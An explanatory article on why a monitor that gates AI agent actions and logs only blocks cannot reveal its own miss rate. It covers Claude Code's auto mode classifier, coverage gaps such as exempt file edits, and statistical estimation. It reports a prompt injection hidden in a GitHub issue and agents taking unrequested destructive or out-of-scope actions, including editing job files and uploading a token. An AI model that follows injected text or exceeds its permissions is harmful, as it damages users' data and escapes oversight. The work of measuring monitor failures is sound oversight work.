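# Estimating how often an AI agent monitor misses when its log records only blocks

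## Agent monitors, their errors and their logs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. It opens files, runs commands, sends messages and edits records, often for long stretches without a person approving each step. Companies that deploy agents often place an automated monitor between the agent and the systems it acts on. The monitor judges the agent's proposed actions and can block them. Vendors also call this monitor a guardrail or a permission classifier.

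Agent monitors block some harmless actions and allow some that the operator's policy forbids. Allowing a forbidden action is a miss, and the miss rate is the share of all policy violations that the monitor allows. Many monitors log every blocked action but no allowed ones, so their logs contain no record of the misses.

### Actions, and where a monitor can check them

In *Securing AI agents*, a post for the software company Datadog, Matsuzaki describes an agent as a loop. The program builds a prompt from the user's request and stored context, then passes it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments. After a tool call, the program adds the result to the context and repeats the loop. Each tool call counts as one action, such as reading a file, writing one, posting data to a web address or running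 a shell command.

A monitor can inspect this loop before the first model call, before a tool runs, after the tool returns, or before the final answer reaches the user. Matsuzaki showed why the position matters by testing a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The user asked for a summary of a GitHub issue whose text contained hidden instructions to fetch a local secret and put it in the reply. A check before the tool call can block the fetch, but a check on the tool's output can only withhold the secret after the tool has retrieved it. Each check in the test also added roughly 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, which gives designers a reason to exempt actions that look safe.

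### One action through auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a monitor, a second language model that Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan in current versions.

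In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the remote server, selects those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them.

Claude Code first compares each action with the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule usually lets the action run at once. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. After the rule check, most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project run without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because users can inspect them through version control. Listing the branches is exempt because it is read-only. The deletion is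 not exempt, so it goes to the classifier if no rule matches it.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict, and tool results, which could carry injected instructions. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, then outputs a single yes-or-no token. If the filter clears the action, it runs. Otherwise, a slower check takes the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. The classifier should block the deletion here because the request was vague, the action is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

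After a block, the agent receives the denial and its reason instead of the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer path. Auto mode pauses and the prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The monitor therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the slower check can only remove blocks. Anthropic found that on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, this check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent, but it also let more of the known violations through.

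Some violations never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, even a narrow allow rule can admit a destructive argument unreviewed, such as a flag that the writer of the rule's prefix did not anticipate. Similarly, GitHub says the firewall around its Copilot agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. An action can also reach a monitor without being judged. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft's Defender has one second to rule on an action by an agent built in Copilot Studio, and that the agent proceeds if Defender returns no answer in that time. Claude Code instead denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict.

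A monitor's coverage is the share of violations that reach it, and the monitor cannot stop a larger share than that. If a monitor has 80 percent coverage and stops 90 percent of the violations it receives, it stops 72 percent of all violations. The remaining 28 percent are misses, whether the monitor misjudged them or never received them.

### Blocking before and reviewing after

Auto mode acts before an agent's action runs. Other monitors read the record of an agent's work afterwards and raise an alert. According to Microsoft, Defender does both for Copilot Studio agents: it blocks suspicious tool calls before they run and watches the agents' audit logs for suspicious activity.

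Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards cannot prevent the harm it finds. But it requires a record of completed actions, so someone else can check the ones the reviewer did not flag. Unlike blocking, reviewing afterwards also does not change what the agent tries next.

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval by reviewing sessions afterward. A model re-graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The review included only sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged, so violations the pipeline missed could not be counted. Block-only logs have the same limitation, because a first filter determines which cases can be reviewed later.

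### Four outcomes and five rates

Whether an action is a violation depends on the policy and on what the user authorised. Under auto mode's rules, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. Anyone who labels actions as violations or harmless therefore needs the conversation as well as the command.

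Setting that label against the monitor's decision gives four possible outcomes. The table fills them with invented counts for 10,000 actions.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 catches (true positives) | 99 false alarms (false positives) | 179 |
| Allowed | 20 misses (false negatives) | 9,801 correct passes (true negatives) | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

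Five rates follow from these counts:

- The catch rate, also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of violations that the monitor blocks: 80 of 100, or 80 percent.
- The miss rate is the share of violations that get through: 20 of 100, or 20 percent. It equals one minus the catch rate.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks: 99 of 9,900, or 1 percent.
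- Precision is the share of blocked actions that are violations: 80 of 179, or about 45 percent.
- Prevalence is the share of all actions that are violations: 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for language models used as monitors, uses the same formulas for the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

The denominators are easy to confuse. More than half of the blocks in the table are false alarms, even with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, because harmless actions outnumber violations by 99 to 1. Misses are 20 percent of the violations but only about 0.2 percent of the allowed actions, so a person reading allowed actions at random would read roughly 490 of them for each miss.

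### What a block-only log contains

A block-only log contains only the actions in the table's first row, 179 of the 10,000. A reviewer can sort those records into catches and false alarms and calculate the precision. Each of the other four rates needs at least one number from the second row, which counts the allowed actions.

Anthropic reported that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a classifier denial, and took this as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". The figure shows that the classifier intervenes, but not how many denials were false alarms or how many violations passed, either in those sessions or in the other 90 percent.

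Product defaults often lead operators to keep records of this kind. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers submit text to its guardrails through an interface named ApplyGuardrail. By default, the response includes only content that breaches the guardrail's configuration, according to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), from the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. When the guardrail takes no action, the response contains the value "NONE", an empty output and an empty assessment. Storing those responses would give a count of the texts that passed, but no detail on how the filters assessed them. Developers can also request entries where nothing was detected, through a setting with two values, INTERVENTIONS and FULL, according to AWS's command reference. Even the FULL setting leaves out word filters and custom text patterns.

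GitHub's firewall for Copilot is another example. When it blocks a network request, it adds a warning to the pull request, the page where developers review a proposed code change. The warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub does not describe a similar notice for requests the firewall allows.

Claude Code's interface lists recent denials in a tab of its permissions screen, where the user can approve a retry. The list is an incomplete record of blocks because it omits actions that Claude Code denied because it had no verdict. Claude Code also writes a transcript of each session, which contains traces of allowed actions. Administrators can switch on telemetry, a feed of events to their own servers that records decisions to allow as well as decisions to deny, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide. For Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app,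 the feed can include the classifier's "allow" and "block" verdicts, according to Anthropic's guide to that product. By default, current versions send only metadata, which omit the arguments of the tool calls. A reviewer with only the metadata can count an allowed shell command but can't judge whether it should have been blocked, because the record doesn't include the command itself.

One reason to log only blocks by default is storage. In the invented example, a full log would hold about 56 times as many records as a log of blocks. Guard-core, a web-security library unrelated to agents, logs blocked requests by default and leaves the logging of all requests off "to avoid high-volume logging in production" (*Logging Configuration*). Another reason is privacy. Records of allowed actions would mostly cover users' ordinary work, including their prompts, file paths and customer data, which a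 company may have good reason not to collect.

Not every product logs only blocks. Cloudflare's gateway for traffic to AI models logs all requests unless the operator turns collection off, which Cloudflare suggests for privacy or compliance. Google's Model Armor screens text going to and from models, and a setting in the operator's template determines whether it logs its checks, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. An operator therefore has to check the product's configuration to learn which rows of the table the log can fill.

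### Why the miss rate matters

The miss rate measures the risk that remains with the monitor in place. If agents attempt *V* violations in a month and the miss rate is *m*, then *m* × *V* of them take effect. Anthropic describes its test of the classifier on a small set of real violations as a measure of "the risk that still remains", and reports a miss rate of 17 percent.

Misses can also do more harm than false alarms. A false alarm in auto mode typically makes the agent retry once, while a miss can let through an action that destroys or discloses data. Anthropic's incident log includes an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database.

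Unlike misses, false alarms interrupt work, so people notice them. Anthropic advises users who meet repeated denials for one destination to add it to the classifier's list of trusted infrastructure. That is sensible if the destination is safe, but each entry allows more actions through. Yang and colleagues compared 22 language models as monitors and found that, for most of them, fewer misses went with more false alarms. Auto mode's slower check shows the same trade-off within a single product. An operator who tunes a monitor against a block-only log can see false alarms fall but cannot tell from that log whether misses have risen.

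## Why a log of blocks does not determine the miss rate

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000,000 actions in a month and its monitor blocks 5,000 of them. Reviewers read every block, confirm 400 as violations and class the other 4,600 as false alarms. The company keeps no record of the 995,000 actions that the monitor allowed, and knows their number only because a separate billing counter totals all actions. Later sections reuse this invented example.

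If the monitor blocked 400 violations and missed *M*, its miss rate is *M* / (400 + *M*). The log records the 400 blocked violations, but it would be the same for any value of *M*.

### One log, many miss rates

Each row of this table describes a month that would leave exactly the same log.

| Misses | All violations | Prevalence | Catch rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
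| 20 | 420 | 0.042% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.460% |
| 1,600 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 80% | 0.461% |
| 79,600 | 80,000 | 8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

In every row, the reviewers read the same 5,000 records and confirm the same 400 violations. With 20 misses, the monitor catches about 95 percent of violations, and with 1,600 it misses four in five. The row with 79,600 misses fits a monitor that blocks one action in 200 at random. If 8 percent of all actions are violations, about 8 percent of randomly chosen blocks will be violations too, which is 400 of 5,000.

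The algebra is short. Call the prevalence *p*, the catch rate *c* and the false alarm rate *f*. Catches make up a share *p* × *c* of all actions, and false alarms make up a share (1 − *p*) × *f*. The log and the counter together give

- *p* × *c* = 400 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004
- (1 − *p*) × *f* = 4,600 / 1,000,000 = 0.0046

The two equations have three unknowns. For any catch rate from about 0.04 percent to 100 percent, the first equation gives a prevalence that fits, and the second then gives a false alarm rate. Ten years of logs would give more precise estimates of the two products but would not separate *p* from *c*. In statistical terms, the miss rate is not identified from this log, because even unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would not determine it exactly.

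The data nearly determine the false alarm rate, *f*, because nearly all actions are harmless. If violations make up at most 1 percent of actions, *f* must lie between 0.460 and 0.465 percent. A company can therefore report a reliable false alarm rate from data that barely constrain its miss rate.

The same problem arises in medical testing. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) discusses studies in which every patient who tests positive gets a definitive check, such as a biopsy, and no patient who tests negative does. Such a study yields the product of prevalence and catch rate, but neither factor alone. It can still give the ratio of two tests' catch rates. In a hypothetical study of 82 patients, CT scans picked up 26 cancers and MRI scans picked up 23. Prevalence is the same for both tests, so it cancels, and CT's catch rate is about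 1.13 times MRI's.

A company could compare the catch rates of two monitors if both judged the same actions and reviewers checked everything that either one flagged. If one flagged 400 violations and the other 300, the ratio of their catch rates would be four to three. But the rates themselves could be 80 and 60 percent, or 8 and 6 percent, depending on how many violations there were in total.

Without further assumptions, the log shows only that the miss rate is between 0 percent, if every allowed action was harmless, and 99.96 percent, if every one was a violation. Outside knowledge can narrow that range. If the company knew that at most one action in 1,000 was a violation, there could be at most 600 misses, and the miss rate could not exceed 60 percent. To lower that maximum to 20 percent, the company would have to know that at most 100 of the 995,000 allowed actions were violations, which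 is nearly what it was trying to find out.

### Rises and falls in the number of blocks

Suppose confirmed blocks rise from 400 one month to 600 the next. The product of prevalence and catch rate has risen by half, but either factor could have caused the increase. Suppose the first month had 2,000 violations, of which 1,600 got through. If violations stayed at 2,000 and the monitor's catch rate rose from 20 to 30 percent, misses fell to 1,400. If the catch rate stayed at 20 percent and the agents attempted 3,000 violations, misses rose to 2,400. The log would show 600 confirmed blocks in both cases. The raw number of blocks is even harder to interpret because it includes false alarms, and an agent that retries a blocked command can add a block each time.

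A fall in blocks is just as ambiguous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. They counted an action as a violation if it touched any object that the task's reference answer did not permit. The three products' monitors blocked 11, 6 and 7 violations respectively. The researchers then specified in each request which objects the agent could change, for example only those that a named user owned, and reran the tasks. This time the monitors blocked no violations because the agents attempted none.

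The number of confirmed blocks dropped to zero, as it would have if someone had switched the monitors off, even though the monitors judged better with the added statement. When the researchers resubmitted the original actions with the statement, miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent.

### Actions without a record and actions without a review

Statisticians call data truncated when cases outside some range never enter the dataset. A block-only log is truncated because allowed actions leave no entries, so nobody can judge them later. The company's billing counter shows how many entries are missing but not what they would have contained.

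If the company logs allowed actions but nobody reviews them, the log lacks only the labels. This is a selective labels problem, a term that D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could replace its loan officers. The lender knew whether borrowers had repaid the loans its officers approved, but it had no repayment data for the applicants they refused. So it could check the model where it was stricter than the officers, but not where it was more lenient.

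A log of blocks does not determine the miss rate because the miss rate is a share of all violations, including unlabelled ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that quantities that depend on the true label in this way are not identified under selective labels without further assumptions.

A company with an agent monitor has one advantage over the lender, whose refused loans have no outcome to discover. An allowed action did run, so a reviewer with a full enough record can still decide weeks later whether it was a violation.

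Even a log of every decision does not determine the miss rate. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitor for customer-facing agents, which screens users' requests and the agents' replies and records every decision to allow or block. The log of screened traffic is therefore not truncated, but Pal and colleagues warn that allow and block rates "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". Estimating those error rates requires examples with known labels, or samples that someone has judged independently of the monitor.

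If reviewers check some allowed actions, but a smaller share of them than of the blocked ones, pooling the reviewed cases makes the monitor seem to miss less often than it does. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But if those patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan catches about 57 percent of cancers.

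### Missing at random, and a zero chance of review

Whether anyone can correct for missing labels depends on why they are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases, which apply to reviews of agent actions as follows:

- Labels are missing completely at random if every action has the same chance of review, whatever its features.
- Labels are missing at random if the chance of review varies, but only with things on record. A company that reviews one in 100 allowed shell commands and one in 1,000 allowed file reads meets this condition, provided it logs which tool the agent used.
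- Labels are missing not at random if the chance of review still depends on the label after accounting for everything on record. A company that reviews allowed actions only when someone complains is in this position, because violations provoke more complaints than harmless actions do.

The name "missing at random" misleads many readers, because labels can be missing at random even when reviewed and unreviewed actions differ systematically. The condition is that other observed variables fully explain the difference, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* When labels are missing not at random, the analyst needs an explicit model, built case by case, of how they came to be missing, according to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*.

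In the invented deployment, reviewers check every blocked action and no allowed ones. Once the monitor's decision is known, an action's chance of review is the same whether or not it was a violation. The labels are therefore missing at random, but the miss rate is still not identified.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers by assuming that labels are missing at random and that there is strict overlap, which means that every kind of case has some minimum chance above zero of getting a label. A log of blocks also fails this second condition. The usual correction weights each reviewed action by one divided by its chance of review, so an action with a one in 100 chance stands for 100 like it. The 995,000 allowed actions had no chance of review, so the data contain no reviewed action to represent them, and no formula can supply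 one.

The company could instead train a model on the 5,000 reviewed blocks and use it to guess which allowed actions were violations. That is extrapolation, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cautions that it may be wrong for a group whose labels nobody observes.

A model trained only on selected cases can even rank risk backwards. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had undergone an invasive test called cardiac catheterisation. The models learned to predict which of these patients would need a stent or bypass. Given one such patient who needed the procedure and one who did not, the models ranked the pair correctly 74 to 77 percent of the time (guessing would score 50). The researchers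 also checked whether the same models could predict serious cardiac events in the next 30 days among patients whom doctors had not tested. There the models ranked pairs correctly only 38 to 48 percent of the time, worse than guessing.

The two groups had different outcome measures, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But Schubert and colleagues also derived the reversal mathematically and reproduced it in a simulation. Doctors tend to test a patient with a normal ECG only when something else worries them, such as symptoms. Among tested patients, those with a normal ECG can therefore be more likely to have disease than those with an abnormal one.

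The same could happen with an agent monitor that reads both the command and the conversation. If it blocks ordinary-looking commands only when the conversation makes them suspicious, the ordinary-looking commands it blocks will often be violations. A model trained on the text of blocked commands could learn to treat ordinary-looking commands as dangerous, and would then misjudge the ones the monitor allowed.

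### Violations that never reach the monitor

Incomplete coverage can make a company undercount misses even if it logs and reviews the monitor's decisions to allow. As a formula:

catch rate = coverage × catch rate on the violations that reach the monitor

A stress test of Claude Code's auto mode makes it possible to measure both. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to tidy up branches, jobs, services or stored files. A user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. For each request, a fixed rule determined which objects the agent had permission to change.

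The researchers ran the requests in isolated containers and extracted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the list of permitted objects. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44.

Of the 253 actions, 142 were violations. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and allowed 115, a miss rate of 81.0 percent. Only 91 of the violations (64.1 percent) went to the classifier, which blocked 27 (29.7 percent) and allowed 64 (70.3 percent). The other 51 never reached it. Multiplying the 64.1 percent coverage by the classifier's 29.7 percent catch rate gives an overall catch rate of 19.0 percent, or 27 of 142.

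The counts that Ji and colleagues give for each type of task allow the same calculation.

| Task | Violations | Reached the classifier | Blocked | Coverage | Catch rate on those reached | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact cleanup | 84 | 35 | 6 | 42% | 17% | 93% |
| Job cancellation | 32 | 30 | 15 | 94% | 50% | 53% |
| Branch cleanup | 22 | 22 | 5 | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Service restart | 4 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
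| All | 142 | 91 | 27 | 64% | 30% | 81% |

The monitor missed the 51 violations because file edits inside the project did not need the classifier's approval. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the environment's jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. The agent was not trying to evade the monitor.

A perfect classifier would still have missed those 51 violations, 36 percent of the total. If every edit had gone to a classifier that caught 29.7 percent of violations, the miss rate would have been 70 percent. A company that knows only the overall miss rate cannot tell whether improving the classifier or sending it every edit would help more.

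Coverage also has to count only violations, because they may reach the monitor at a different rate from actions in general. Ji and colleagues report that 36.8 percent of all actions bypassed the classifier, so 63.2 percent reached it. The rate for violations was similar, at 64.1 percent, but the rates differed for job cancellation. Only 53 percent of job cancellation actions reached the classifier, because 42 of the 89 were exempt edits. But 94 percent of the violations reached it, because nearly all the edits changed jobs that the user had permission to cancel and so were not violations.

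The 51 violations that bypassed the classifier would not have appeared in any log of its verdicts, even one that included every decision to allow. The researchers found them in the record of the agent's own actions. Measuring coverage requires such a record, made independently of the monitor.

The 81 percent figure comes from a hard test and is not an estimate of auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden objects side by side, used one model and ran each request once. They warn against extrapolating to production traffic, and attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17 percent to the different workloads.

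In the later experiment with added statements, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same 128 tasks and newer versions of the products. With the original requests, Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 violations, or 54 percent. This rate is comparable to the 70.3 percent figure, not the 81.0 percent one, because they counted only actions that an agent submitted to the monitor. The rate is also imprecise. When they resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, the monitor missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

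Of the 143 violations found across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the earlier tool outputs. A reviewer who read the whole conversation but not those rules would have had no basis for calling the actions violations. The count of 400 confirmed violations in the invented deployment also depends on which rules the reviewers can see. A miss rate means little unless the company also states which rules the reviewers used to label violations.

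### Comparing harm among flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval shows how selection can affect a published result, because it covered only sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had opted in to data use. Anthropic looked for actions that the user had not explicitly asked for and that did at least as much harm as deleting rows from a production database. It found such actions in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

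These are shares of flagged sessions. To find how often such harm occurs per session in each mode, we would also need to know what share of sessions the pipeline flagged and how much harm it overlooked, but Anthropic's post gives neither number.

Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of each, reviewers would have found 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 24 under auto mode. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the counts would be 63 and 72, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode has the higher count whenever the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions.

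The flagging rates could differ for several reasons. Auto mode lets an agent work longer without interruption, so each session contains more actions that could trigger a flag. If a denial by the classifier can itself trigger a flag, the auto mode group would also include sessions in which the monitor had already stopped the harm, which would lower the group's percentage. Users also choose their mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

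A 2.6-fold difference in flagging is large, so the result is some evidence in auto mode's favour. It directly supports only the narrower claim that, among sessions this pipeline flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode. It does not give a miss rate for either mode, because a session may be free of harm only because the agent never attempted any. Anthropic's separate experiment with planted dangerous commands avoids this problem because the researchers knew how many there were.

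### Denials as evidence that a monitor works

Anthropic cited the denials in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions as evidence that auto mode was doing real work "without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure supports the claim about legitimate tasks better than the claim about real work, because it means that at most about 10 percent of sessions had a false alarm.

False alarms alone could produce a share of that size. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on its own employees' tool calls. If the same rate applied at Gusto and false alarms were independent from call to call, the chance of at least one in a session of 26 harmless calls would be 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10 percent. A monitor that never caught a violation could match the reported share, and so could one that caught every violation and raised no false alarms.

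Reviewing the blocked actions and confirming some as violations would improve the evidence less than one might expect. In the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Codex's monitor blocked 18 actions under the original requests, and 6 of them were violations. Someone who reviewed only those blocks might have concluded from that one-third share that the monitor was useful. Yet it had blocked 6 of 84 violations (7 percent) and 12 of 116 harmless actions (10 percent). A third of its blocks were violations because violations made up 42 percent of the actions it judged.

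## What repeated blocks of the same agent can show

If each record in a block-only log includes a session identifier, a company can count how often its monitor blocked the same agent during one piece of work. Suppose the 400 confirmed violations in the invented deployment came from 300 sessions, of which 220 had one blocked violation, 60 had two and 20 had three.

The log has no entry for sessions in which the monitor blocked nothing, but the number of blocks in each logged session gives a rough idea of how many such sessions there were. If most logged sessions have only one block, many similar sessions probably had none, but if most have several, probably few had none.

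### Estimating the sessions that had no block

The simplest estimate assumes that the number of blocks in a session follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when it has many chances to occur and each chance is small. If sessions average *b* blocks, the chance that a session has none is e⁻ᵇ. The log leaves out the sessions with none, so its counts follow a zero-truncated Poisson distribution, whose average is *b* / (1 − e⁻ᵇ). The calculation then runs as follows:

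- The sessions in the log average 400 / 300 = 1.333 blocks.
- Setting *b* / (1 − e⁻ᵇ) equal to 1.333 gives *b* ≈ 0.606.
- With that average, a session has a 54.6 percent chance of no block and a 45.4 percent chance of at least one.
- The 300 sessions in the log are therefore about 45.4 percent of 660, which leaves about 360 with no block.

This assumes that every session has the same *b*. If some sessions are more prone to blocks than others, the log over-represents the prone ones and the estimate comes out too low. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound that allows for such differences. It uses only f₁, the number of sessions with one block, and f₂, the number with two:

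f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 220² / (2 × 60) ≈ 403

If all sessions share one *b*, this formula gives the expected number of sessions with no block. If *b* varies, the true number is higher, apart from chance variation in the counts. Here the bound exceeds the Poisson estimate because a single *b* fits the counts imperfectly. The Poisson fit predicts about 66 sessions with two blocks and 13 with three, but the log has 60 and 20.

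Ecologists developed these methods to estimate the size of animal populations from how often they caught each animal. Greene and Stollmack (1981), in *Estimating the Number of Criminals*, used Poisson models of arrest histories to estimate how many offenders had never been arrested. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, studied illegal firearm owners in five Dutch police regions. In 1998 and 1999, the police there caught 2,561 people once with an illegal firearm, 72 twice and 5 three times. The researchers estimated that about 60,000 more owners had never been caught. Under their model, an owner had roughly a 4 percent chance of being caught at all.

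The firearms estimate depended heavily on how the model accounted for differences between people. With one average for everyone, the total was about 44,000 owners. When the researchers let the average vary with age, sex, region and criminal history, the total rose to about 63,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 44,000 to 81,000. For drunk drivers, the same characteristics didn't explain all of the variation, so van der Heijden and colleagues treated their total of 113,771 as a lower bound.

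A more flexible model, the negative binomial, allows for unexplained differences. But Cruyff and Van der Heijden (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis and calibration of population size estimates*, point out that its parameters often can't be uniquely determined from counts that lack the zeros. They suggest fixing the amount of unexplained variation at an assumed value to see how much the estimate depends on it.

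### Why the number of unseen sessions is not a miss rate

The police study estimated how many people owned illegal guns. The company's question is closer to how often someone who carried an illegal gun got caught. The firearms data cannot answer that, because the average number of arrests per owner is the number of occasions for arrest multiplied by the chance of arrest on each, and the data do not separate the two. The researchers needed only the product to estimate the number of owners.

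The same product appears in the monitor's log. Suppose the number of violations an agent attempts in a session is Poisson with mean *m*, and the monitor blocks each one independently with probability *s*, its catch rate. Then blocks are Poisson with mean *m* × *s*, and misses are Poisson with mean *m* × (1 − *s*). Statisticians call this splitting "thinning". The two counts are independent, which is awkward for the company because the number of blocks in a session carries no information about the number of misses in it.

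The log can therefore be used to estimate only the product *m* × *s* ≈ 0.606, not *m* or *s* separately. The values in each row of this table would produce the same expected counts of sessions with one, two and three blocks, and the same 360 sessions with none.

| Catch rate | Attempts per session | Unblocked sessions with no attempt | Unblocked sessions with misses | Misses in all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
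| 100% | 0.61 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.51 | 145 | 215 | 600 |
| 20% | 3.03 | 32 | 328 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 12.1 | 0 | 360 | 7,600 |

None of the 360 unseen sessions contains a violation if the monitor catches everything, but nearly all of them contain missed violations if it catches only one in 20. Chao's bound has the same limitation because it also counts sessions without a block, whether or not they contained violations.

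Knowing the total number of sessions would not separate the two factors either, but it would show how strongly the blocks cluster. Suppose the company ran 50,000 sessions that month. If every session had the same chance of a block, we would expect fewer than two sessions to have two of the 400 blocks. The log has 60 sessions with two blocks and 20 with three. Blocked violations are therefore heavily concentrated in a small group of sessions, and the company can conclude this without assuming anything about the catch rate. The estimate of 360 covers only sessions resembling that group, and leaves out the tens of thousands in which a block was never likely.

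Clustering has at least two possible causes. Some tasks may give an agent many separate occasions to break the rules, or the agent may have attempted one violation, been blocked and tried again.

### Retries after a block

The Poisson model assumes that a block doesn't affect what the agent does next. A retry model drops that assumption. Suppose an agent attempts a violation and the monitor blocks it with probability *s*. If the attempt gets through, the agent succeeds and stops. If the monitor blocks it, the agent gives up with probability *g* and otherwise tries again, with the same probability of being blocked.

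After any block, another follows only if the agent tries again and the monitor catches it again, which has probability *s* × (1 − *g*). We can calculate this product directly from the log. Of the 400 blocks, 100 followed an earlier block in the same session, with one in each of the 60 sessions that had two blocks and two in each of the 20 that had three. The product is therefore 100 / 400, or 0.25.

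Since *g* cannot be negative, *s* must be at least 0.25, and since *s* cannot exceed 1, *g* can be at most 0.75. Any pair of values between those limits fits the log equally well.

| Chance of giving up after a block | Catch rate | Sessions with an attempt | Of these, never blocked | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 50% | 600 | 300 | 400 |
| 75% | 100% | 300 | 0 | 0 |

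In the top row, agents never give up, so every violation eventually gets through even though the monitor blocks a quarter of the attempts. In the bottom row, no violations get through. The number of sessions that attempted a violation but had no block ranges from 0 to 900, and there is no particular reason to prefer the Poisson estimate of 360 to other values in that range.

This still improves on the Poisson model, which allowed any catch rate. With more data, the company could locate the lower limit more precisely (400 blocks place it between about 21 and 29 percent, allowing for chance), but the upper limit would stay at 100 percent.

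To narrow the range, the company needs to know how often agents give up. OpenAI has published a little evidence from Auto-review, a monitor that reviews its Codex agent's requests to act outside a sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which the monitor denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

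Seven cases without a repeat would be only weak evidence that agents mostly give up, and hence that a product of 0.25 implies a high catch rate, because the sample is very small and the snapshot does not separate denied violations from false alarms. An agent denied a harmless action may find another route more easily than one whose task seems to require the forbidden step.

The company cannot measure *g* from its own log. When no second block follows, the agent may have given up, or it may have tried again and succeeded. To distinguish these cases, the company would need records of allowed actions, with an identifier that links each retry to the original attempt.

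### Blocks that change what happens next

The retry model assumes that a block can make the agent give up, but that every attempt has the same chance of being blocked. In practice, a block can also change that chance for later attempts.

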